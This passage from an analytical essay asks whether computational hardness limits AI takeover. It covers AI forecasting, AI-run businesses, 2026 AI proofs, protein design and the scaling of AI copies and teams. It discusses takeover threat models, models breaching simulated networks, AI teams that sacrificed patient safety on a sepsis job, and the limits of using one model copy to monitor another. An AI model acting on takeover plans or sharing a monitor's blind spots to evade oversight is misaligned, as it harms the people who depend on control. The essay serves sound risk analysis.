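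Technical work can also need long-term plans. A reader of the essay gave the example of the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. If the best AI scientists need to plan this way, companies will have a strong reason to build AI that can. AI that plans only for the short term would still help people defend themselves, but only if they could trust it and it were nearly as capable as the AI they faced.

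### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman support the first step with the average scores of Swedish men in army entrance tests, which they took from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The average for all men is about 5, and the standard deviation is two points.

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |
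| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 |
| Economists | 7.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 |

Leaders score lower on intelligence tests than professionals do, although Barak and Edelman think leaders' work requires longer-range decisions. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. But doctors score only 1.2 standard deviations above average, so the same reasoning would imply that intelligence isn't the key to medicine either.

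The scores also rise with the size of the firm. Chief executives of the largest firms, who presumably make the most far-reaching decisions, score almost as high as lawyers. AI Impacts suggests another explanation for the remaining gap: leaders also need qualities such as charisma, and few people have all the qualities required. Medical and law schools select for academic ability in a way that elections do not.

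The data show that people can become leaders without exceptional test scores, but not how much a leader would gain from being more intelligent. They are also very weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting contests provide more direct evidence about how well AI can predict the future. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, in which AI systems estimate the probability of future events. Some questions come from prediction markets and similar websites, and a program generates the others from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The institute compares the AI systems' estimates with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

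In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these, from the company Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

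Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out a weakness in the comparison: the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Hatch adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer systems answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

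Copying is another possible problem, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters did worse than the price and that none reliably beat it. A system can therefore score well on these questions without adding any information beyond the market price.

A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by pitting a team of the ten best bots against ten professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where 0 means a tie:

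| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were really better. Four of them still beat every individual bot.

AI's main advantage in forecasting seems to be the amount of research it can do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. A system from Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. A year earlier, he had thought AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

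AI may do even better against ordinary managers. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The people were 346 managers and three trained investors, not professional forecasters. The best model ranked about 79 percent of project pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60 percent for the best human.

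### How much better forecasts could get

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* roughly estimates how far AI could improve on the best human forecasts. Suppose a prediction market run by very good forecasters gives a 50 percent chance to something that will happen. By this estimate, the best possible AI would, on average, give it between 54 and 62 percent. The estimate relies on analogies, including one with AI's lead over people in chess, so the ceiling could be much higher or lower. A low ceiling would support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting.

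Even a small advantage could be valuable to an AI that made many bets. If it won 54 percent of even-money bets and staked 8 percent of its money on each, it would typically multiply its money about 25 times over 1,000 bets. This assumes that it could find that many such bets and that other traders didn't copy it.

Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the planner takes a particular action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions in tests about a year earlier. Experts told him that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters on them. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with the strategy game *Freeciv*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

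People and AI have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in November. An AI planning a multi-year takeover would have to predict how quickly its rivals and the defenders' tools would improve, and forecasts of this kind have been the least reliable.

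### AI in charge of a business

Making a good forecast is not the same as carrying out a long project. Andon Labs, a company that lets AI systems run real businesses, has tested this directly. In its latest experiment, three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules, which banned unsolicited sales messages. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* come to:

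| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it spent so little. But 77 hours is a very short time to make a new business profitable, and many human founders would also have lost money.

A much longer test began in April 2026, when Andon Labs put Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm, with human staff to serve the customers. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor seating, but ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes failed to order bread in time. By November the café was still losing money. Most days it made fewer than ten sales, and running the AI often cost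 as much as the day's revenue or more, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

Luna, the AI manager of a shop in San Francisco, had similar trouble with its memory. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written.

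These results fit Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would be more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-designed computer network in 15 hours, yet it sold nothing in three days. But chaos doesn't explain mistakes such as forgetting to order bread. A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed Mona's mistakes on the limited amount of text the model can consider at once, so it loses track of old orders. Developers may be able to fix this with better memory, so such failures might not prevent a takeover that takes months.

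## Scientific and mathematical research

AI systems settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics in the same year that AI managers struggled to run a shop and a café. People who expect hard problems to hold AI back had often used research as an example. In the five-premise argument that Gwern reconstructed, agents can supposedly solve only small instances of tasks such as theorem proving. Naam thought that raising a machine's intelligence might well be exponentially difficult, since even some important cases of protein folding are. Theorem proving and simplified versions of protein folding are NP-hard, yet AI has made great progress in both fields.

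### The complexity of finding a proof

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer can check such a proof quickly, but finding one is much harder. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is in NP if n counts towards the problem's size, because the proof is the evidence for a "yes".

Deciding whether a statement has a short proof is also NP-hard. We can turn any 3-SAT problem into the statement "some setting of these variables satisfies all these conditions". If such a setting exists, we can prove the statement briefly by writing the setting down and checking each condition. If none exists, the statement is false and a sound system has no proof of it. An efficient way to tell which statements have short proofs would therefore efficiently solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP. Without a limit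 on proof length, the question is undecidable, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936.

In 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that if searching for a proof of length n took time proportional to n or n^2, machines could completely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) recalls a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. The joke was that anyone who proved P = NP would collect all $7 million by using the result to find the other six proofs.

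If P ≠ NP, no efficient method finds every short proof. But mathematicians don't need every short proof, and AI found many in 2026 without such a method.

### What AI proved in 2026

The run of results began in May, when an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

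On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to n can stray from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

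Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and volunteers had confirmed that its final theorem matched the accepted statement of the hypothesis and run the proof through several independently written checkers. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction so far, while several without one had.

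Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). OpenAI's own results pose a similar problem. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. An AI can use a theorem that no human understands, so this delay holds back mathematicians more than it holds back AI.

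People contributed more to some results than to others. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model, without human input, found the core of the paper's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. The model wrote 14 million tokens to do so, or very roughly ten million words.

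### How AI found proofs without a shortcut

Nobody could have found the Riemann proof by trying every possible text. If its lines average 40 characters from an alphabet of 100, the number of possible texts as long as the proof has more than a billion digits.

Mathematicians avoid most of this search by dividing a proof into lemmas, smaller results they can prove separately. Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas and a model needs 1,000 attempts to get each one right. The model would need about 20,000 attempts if it could check each lemma separately, but about 10^60 if it could check only the finished proof. The method works only if the lemmas are well chosen, but models can learn a lot about choosing them from centuries of published mathematics.

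The problems people care about also tend to have easier related problems. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain points all lie on a particular line. Mathematicians had long known that the points were less than 1/2 away from the line, and AI had lowered this bound to 3/8 before Alpöge's proof lowered it to zero. A randomly generated statement would probably have no partial results to build on or similar theorem to imitate.

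The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow thinks we are heading toward "Optiland", his name for a world with most of the benefits of P = NP but with secure cryptography. In Computational Complexity, he asks what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they couldn't already do by other means. One answer is that they could settle the problems that AI failed to solve. A practical method for every NP problem would either find a proof of a given length or show that none exists, and existing AI systems can't guarantee either.

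### What the solved problems leave uncertain

The famous results are a selected sample. OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given before the October release, as Computational Complexity points out. If the 372 problems are all it solved, it failed on more than 3,300 others. Some of those may need only a better model or a longer search, and others may have no proof short enough for any machine to find, but the failures alone don't show which.

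P versus NP was still open at the start of December. Yam News reported in late November that two other Millennium Prize Problems, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, were also open. Aaronson thinks a proof of P ≠ NP is close, but *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) advises "don't hold your breath". Fortnow believes the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

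An expert's feeling that a problem is out of reach is weak evidence that it is, because recent predictions of this kind have a poor record. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, but within five years it was finding the proofs itself. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. On 24 November OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Aaronson had never expected proving that the exponent was above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

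It is also unclear whether the Riemann proof required more than human ability. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it is correct, a person reached the result at about the same time as AI did.

Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams takes this possibility seriously but suggests that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The evidence from the AI-run businesses supports Williams's view. But coding is one of those fields, and the same generation of models can take over a well-designed computer network, so even a narrow ability could be dangerous.

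### Protein folding

Protein folding was an even more popular example of a problem that would stop AI. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its shape by trying every possible one. If each link of a 100-link chain can take three positions, there are 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

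Researchers simplified the problem to study it mathematically. In the best-known model, each link either avoids water or doesn't, and the chain has to fit on a grid without crossing itself. The best fold puts as many water-avoiding links as possible side by side. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid. Other researchers had found similar results for other models earlier in the decade.

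These theorems cover every possible chain, including ones that no living thing has ever made. Natural proteins are a very unusual selection, because a protein that kept getting stuck in the wrong shape would usually be useless or harmful to the organism that made it, and evolution tended to eliminate it. The proteins that remain mostly fold reliably, so they are easy instances, at least for nature.

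The folded shapes of proteins were still difficult to predict. A simulation that follows every atom has to advance by about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time, so simulating a single millisecond takes about a trillion steps. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 avoided the simulation and instead learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over several decades. It also compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two links in the protein's chain touch, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so links that change together are probably close to each other in the folded shape.

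At an international contest in predicting protein structures in 2020, AlphaFold 2 typically placed a protein's backbone to within about the width of an atom. Its error was about a third of the next best method's. By July 2022, Google DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science. The European Bioinformatics Institute, its partner in the project, considered about 35 percent of the predictions highly accurate and another 45 percent good enough for many purposes.

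The hardness theorems still hold after AlphaFold, and nobody has an efficient method for folding every chain on a grid. Critics were wrong to extend those theorems to natural proteins. They assumed that the strong form of the hardness assumption held for these proteins, but evolution had already filtered out most of the difficult cases. AlphaFold also depended on decades of laboratory work. An AI with the same computing power but no known structures to learn from would have done much worse.

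### Designing new proteins

Someone designing a new molecular machine can't rely on evolution in the same way, because a new protein has no relatives to compare it with and evolution has not tested whether it folds. The machine's parts must also move, fit together and work inside a crowded cell, and biologists have far less data on such behaviour than on fixed structures.

However, protein designers have the advantage of choosing which problem to solve. There are about 10^130 possible chains of 100 amino acids, and a designer needs only one that works. Designers can therefore stick to simple, very stable shapes that software predicts well.

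Protein design has worked best for binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target such as a virus or a toxin. Watson and colleagues reported in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023) that about 19 percent of their designs worked, whereas earlier methods had often required thousands of attempts. Pacesa and colleagues raised the average success rate to 46 percent in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), though the rate varied greatly between targets. Enzymes are harder to design because they have to control a chemical reaction. In *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (2025), Lauko and colleagues made new enzymes that carry out a multistep reaction, but they needed several rounds of design and testing.

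At the start of 2026, AI designers therefore had a good chance of making a simple binder in a few attempts, but success was much less certain for anything with moving parts. None of these proteins is close to the self-copying factory in Yudkowsky's 2022 plan. Suppose a machine needed 20 new parts and each design had a 46 percent chance of working. The chance that all 20 would work on the first attempt is about one in 5.6 million, which supports titotal's scepticism about untested designs. But a designer who could test each part separately would need only about 43 designs on average to get 20 working parts. Making the parts work together would take an unknown number of further experiments.

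### Open-ended research questions

AI faces a different difficulty when nobody has given it a precise question. Mathematicians chose most of the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, and a proof checker could recognise a correct answer. In open-ended research, a poor idea can look good until someone spends months on it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang measured this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), using ideas for research on language models. Reviewers had earlier rated an AI's proposals as more novel than those of human experts. The researchers then had 43 specialists each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers scored the results without knowing whose idea it was. Scores fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the experts', and the AI's lead disappeared. The AI's ideas came from a 2024 model, so newer models may do better, but they will still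 need a way to find out which of their ideas are good.

### How the cost of checking shapes AI's advantage

AI's advantage in research should be largest where it can check its results quickly and cheaply. Suppose that in every field, 1 percent of an AI's ideas work, so it needs 100 attempts on average to find one that does. The times below roughly illustrate how long a single check might take.

| Research | How to check a result | Time per check | 100 checks in a row |
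|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | 1 minute | under 2 hours |
| Faster program | Run it on test cases | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| New protein binder | Make it and see if it sticks | 2 weeks | nearly 4 years |
| New drug | Give it to patients in trials | 6 years | 600 years |

Running the checks in parallel can greatly reduce these figures. A laboratory can test a hundred proteins at once, which would cut the four years to two weeks. Testing a hundred drugs on patients at once would require far more money, far more volunteers and regulators' permission. Better predictions reduce the number of tests needed in every field, and they save the most time where each test is slow. An AI whose ideas work half the time needs only two attempts on average.

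For takeover risk, the most worrying research in the near term is at the top of the table, where results are quick to check. It includes the search for software flaws and weaknesses in ciphers, as well as much of AI research. Developing a new weapon or molecular factory is further down. The basic hardness assumption doesn't prevent either kind of research. The strong form of the assumption has already failed for many important theorems and most natural proteins, but it could still hold for complicated molecular machines.

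## Speed, copies and teams

An AI can outdo people without finding better answers than they do. It could reach the same answers sooner, or put far more workers on the job. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms that a superintelligence could take. A reading group's notes on the book, *Superintelligence 5*, summarise them roughly as follows:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
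- **Collective superintelligence** is a large group of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many fields.
- **Quality superintelligence** can do thinking that people cannot do in practice, as people can do thinking that other animals cannot.

Running an AI faster and running more copies of it both multiply the amount of thinking it can do. A million copies, each a thousand times faster than a person, can together do a billion times as much thinking as one person. If the work consists of separate tasks, such as reading other people's emails, they can read a billion times as many. But if the work is a search that takes twice as long with each added variable, they can handle only about 30 more variables than one person could in the same time.

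Quality can make the search itself smaller. Suppose an AI plans ten moves ahead with 30 options at each move, which gives about 590 trillion sequences. If it can judge that only three options are worth considering each time, about 59,000 sequences remain. An AI without that judgement would have to search ten billion times faster to finish in the same time.

This makes quality the most valuable of the three kinds of superintelligence on hard problems, but also the one whose value the hardness assumption could reduce most. The basic form of the assumption leaves plenty of room for better judgement. If the strong form holds for a problem, no method reliably narrows the search on the cases that matter, so a quality superintelligence would do little better there than a person. Speed and numbers would still be useful for everything else.

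### Whether quality reduces to speed and numbers

Quality superintelligence is also the hardest form to define. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* gives Bostrom's definition as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". This leaves open what the qualitative difference is. Barak and Edelman compare speed superintelligence to a processor's clock speed and collective superintelligence to running many processors at once. They call quality "not well defined" and presume that it emerges once a system has enough of the other two.

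Barak and Edelman base this on a property of computers called universality. Very simple machines can do only certain kinds of calculation, but beyond a fairly low threshold of complexity, any machine with enough time and memory can do whatever any other can. After that, the resources of the whole system matter more than the sophistication of its parts. They think something similar happened to people. Newton was not necessarily cleverer than Archimedes, but he lived later and could build on more of other people's work.

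However, universality only means that a simple machine could run a better program if it had one, and finding that program may be the hard part. An advantage that reduces to speed in theory can also still be out of reach for anything slower. Gwern adds that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks might in some sense come to understand human civilisation, but that no such ant will ever exist.

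Bostrom's evidence was that small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have abilities that no other animal has, although they don't belong to a huge collective intelligence. This shows that individual brains matter, but not how much, because even a small band inherits a lot of knowledge.

AI models get better largely because developers spend more computation on training them. But running an existing model more often may not make up for lower quality. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to take over the UK's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. Thousands of copies of GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded, but nobody has shown this.

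The distinction may matter less in the long run. Bostrom argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, so an AI that was only fast could use its speed to look for better ways of thinking.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole, because the other parts still take as long as before. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project, and an AI thinks s times faster than the people it replaces, the project goes faster by a factor of:

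1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 are thinking and 20 are physical tests. An AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the 80 days to 0.8, so the project takes 20.8 days and is 4.8 times faster. Even an AI that thought infinitely fast would still need 20 days for the tests, so the project could be at most five times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speedup if thinking is 10 times faster | Speedup if thinking is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
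|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | none |

A purely digital project gets the full speedup only if its programs also run faster, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the time a program takes to run. For a mind a thousand times faster than ours, waiting one minute for a program to finish would be like waiting almost 17 hours.

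The law also assumes that the plan stays the same. If the AI used its extra thinking to design better experiments and needed only half as many, the 100-day project would take 10.8 days, a speedup of more than nine times. Much of the disagreement between titotal and Yudkowsky is about how far an AI could shrink the slow part in this way.

People are often the slow part. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the technological progress of the last century happens ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If technology sped up tenfold and people did not, it would be as though everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Requiring human approval slows an AI down, but it gives less protection if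 people have no time to understand what they are approving.

### The Bun rewrite

A software project in May 2026 shows what many fast copies of an AI can do together. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. They translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, supervised them alone. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can inspect the finished program.

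At the busiest times, about 64 copies worked at once. One copy wrote each change, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth made the corrections. Within about two minutes of starting on the full set of files, some copies were using commands that set aside or discarded changes other copies were still making. Sumner banned those commands and split the copies into four groups of 16, each with its own version of the code.

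The copies wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. By the end of the third day they had a full draft, but none of it worked. When they tried to turn it into a running program, they got about 16,000 error messages. They spent about eight more days fixing errors, running tests and fixing the problems the tests exposed. Even if they had written the draft instantly, the project would have taken more than a week.

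Some delays had nothing to do with intelligence. The computer ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and a single slow search could freeze it for minutes. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an unofficial analysis of the project's records, found that the copies typically saved a change every nine seconds, but checking a change meant building the program, which took minutes.

The project was also unusually easy to divide. The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and the copies could translate most of its 1,448 files separately. Bun's existing tests made about a million checks and worked whichever language the program was written in. A team inventing a new program would have had none of these advantages.

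### How fast models work and how many can run

The analysis of Bun's records estimates that each copy wrote about 150 tokens a second. A token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so this is about 110 words a second, more than 40 times as fast as people speak. But if all 64 copies had worked throughout the 11 days, they would have spent almost 17,000 hours on the project, compared with the 6,000 or so that three engineers work in a year. By this measure, the copies were slower per hour than the engineers would have been, partly because three of every four were checking or correcting another's work. They finished about 33 times sooner because there were many of them and they never stopped.

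We can roughly estimate how many such copies a developer could run. Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as having it read or write the same amount later. If a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could process about 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 10 million a second. Sumner reports that the Bun copies read 5.9 billion tokens of new text and wrote 690 million, which averages about 108 tokens a second for each of the 64 copies. At that rate, the chips could run almost 100,000 copies at once.

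The true figure could be several times lower, because chips are usually less efficient at writing text than at training. It could be much higher, because large developers own more chips than they use for one training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an October 2024 essay that he expected that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. He added that the physical world, or the software a model works with, might slow the copies down.

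These numbers are also growing quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the amount of thinking AI systems do is growing more than 500 times faster than the amount people do. This compares growth rates, not amounts, but with a gap that large, AI systems would soon do more thinking than people.

### Work that more copies cannot speed up

*Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do nearly anything a comparable group can, and can also do work that a group cannot divide. Its example is looking for one fact on the internet. Ten people will usually find it only slightly sooner than one person, while someone who thinks and reads ten times faster will find it in a tenth of the time. Mathematicians also cannot divide up a proof if each step depends on the one before.

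Amdahl's law applies here too. If workers can divide 95 percent of a job among themselves and one of them has to do the rest alone, 64 workers finish about 15 times as fast as one, and 1,000 finish about 20 times as fast, which is the limit for any number of workers.

Workers also duplicate one another's work. If 1,000 copies each choose at random from 1,000 equally promising ideas, they will try about 632 different ones. Copies of the same model may do much worse, because they tend to choose the same ideas. A coordinator could give each copy a different idea, but coordination also takes work. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software manager Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because somebody has to train them and everyone has more colleagues to talk to. Copies of an AI need hardly any training, but the number of pairs that might have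 to communicate still grows quickly, from 2,016 among 64 workers to more than 450,000 among 950.

Human science may already suffer from this problem. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances from four lists and calculated that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew about as much, so the commenter concluded that adding more achieves almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, explained that each experiment had to be far more complicated than the last. The researcher also doubted that we could go back to the number of scientists in the 1700s without slowing progress, which is a strong objection. AI will face the same difficulty if discoveries really are getting harder, but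 it may have less trouble if the cause is that nobody can read everyone else's work.

### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The study tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, and gave single agents and teams the same amount of computation.

| Task | Teams compared with a single agent |
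|---|---|
| Financial analysis | up to 81% better |
| Browsing the web | up to 9% better |
| Planning in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones | 39% to 70% worse |

Teams did well when the agents could work on separate parts of a problem, as in financial analysis. In the planning game, they used too much of their computation on messages, and no agent had all the information. Adding agents also tended to worsen results when a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. Mistakes spread much further when the agents worked independently than when a central agent checked their results.

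The comparison is a fair test of how to organise a fixed amount of computation, but it is less informative about an AI that can add hardware. A team of ten with ten times the computation might beat a single agent even where Kim and colleagues found that teams do worse. Their statistical model also explained only about 37 percent of the variation in results. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise finds that a team's efficiency does not rise in proportion to its size, and that structured coordination helps to control communication overhead.

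Searching a database is a nearly ideal job for a large team, because each agent can examine a different part and report only what looks interesting. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a result from such a search, in which the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that about 950 agents took part. They found 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). The discovery's originality is disputed, as Hunt (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, but the size of the search is not. The agents could divide the search among themselves, but nobody yet knew what the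 enzyme system does, and finding out takes laboratory work.

### Why teams can be less safe than their members

A team can also behave worse than any of its members would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same jobs. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. For Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude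 models and five points or less for the remaining two.

More capable models had larger gaps on this job, but not on a second one, in which the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't tell how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different job.

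The researchers had another model read the agents' records. In the sepsis job, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it, and some agents treated the problem as someone else's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about four points. The evidence for this explanation was much weaker in the news job.

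The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. In the sepsis job, this raised the teams' scores by about 32 points. Asking the agents to review one another's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on jobs designed to force a choice between safety and money. Still, the results show that many AI workers could cause harm together without any of them planning it. They also suggest a weakness in an AI conspiracy, because its members might likewise overlook problems outside their own tasks.

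### Shared knowledge and shared mistakes

A person needs many years of practice to become a champion Go player, and a country may have to introduce the game to millions of children to find one. Gwern points out that a program as good as a champion can be copied to another computer. Each copy starts with everything the original learned in training. Afterwards, agents working in separate conversations can use each other's findings only if they write them down or send a message, and a message leaves things out.

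Copies share their weaknesses too. Suppose two reviewers each miss one mistake in ten. A mistake gets past both only one time in 100 if their errors are independent, but it could get past both nearly one time in ten if they are copies that overlook the same things. In the Bun project, the reviewers and tests missed 19 faults that were later found and that the old program did not have. Most came from code that looked almost the same in both languages but behaved differently. Several copies of one model could easily all miss such a difference.

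If people who want to control AI find a trick that exposes one copy's bad intentions, it will probably work on the others, and they can correct the model once and replace every copy. But if they miss a problem, they may miss it in 100,000 copies. Using one copy to watch another is also risky, because the watcher may have the same blind spots or even the same aims. Using a different company's model as the watcher would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data may still share some mistakes.

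### What limits speed and numbers

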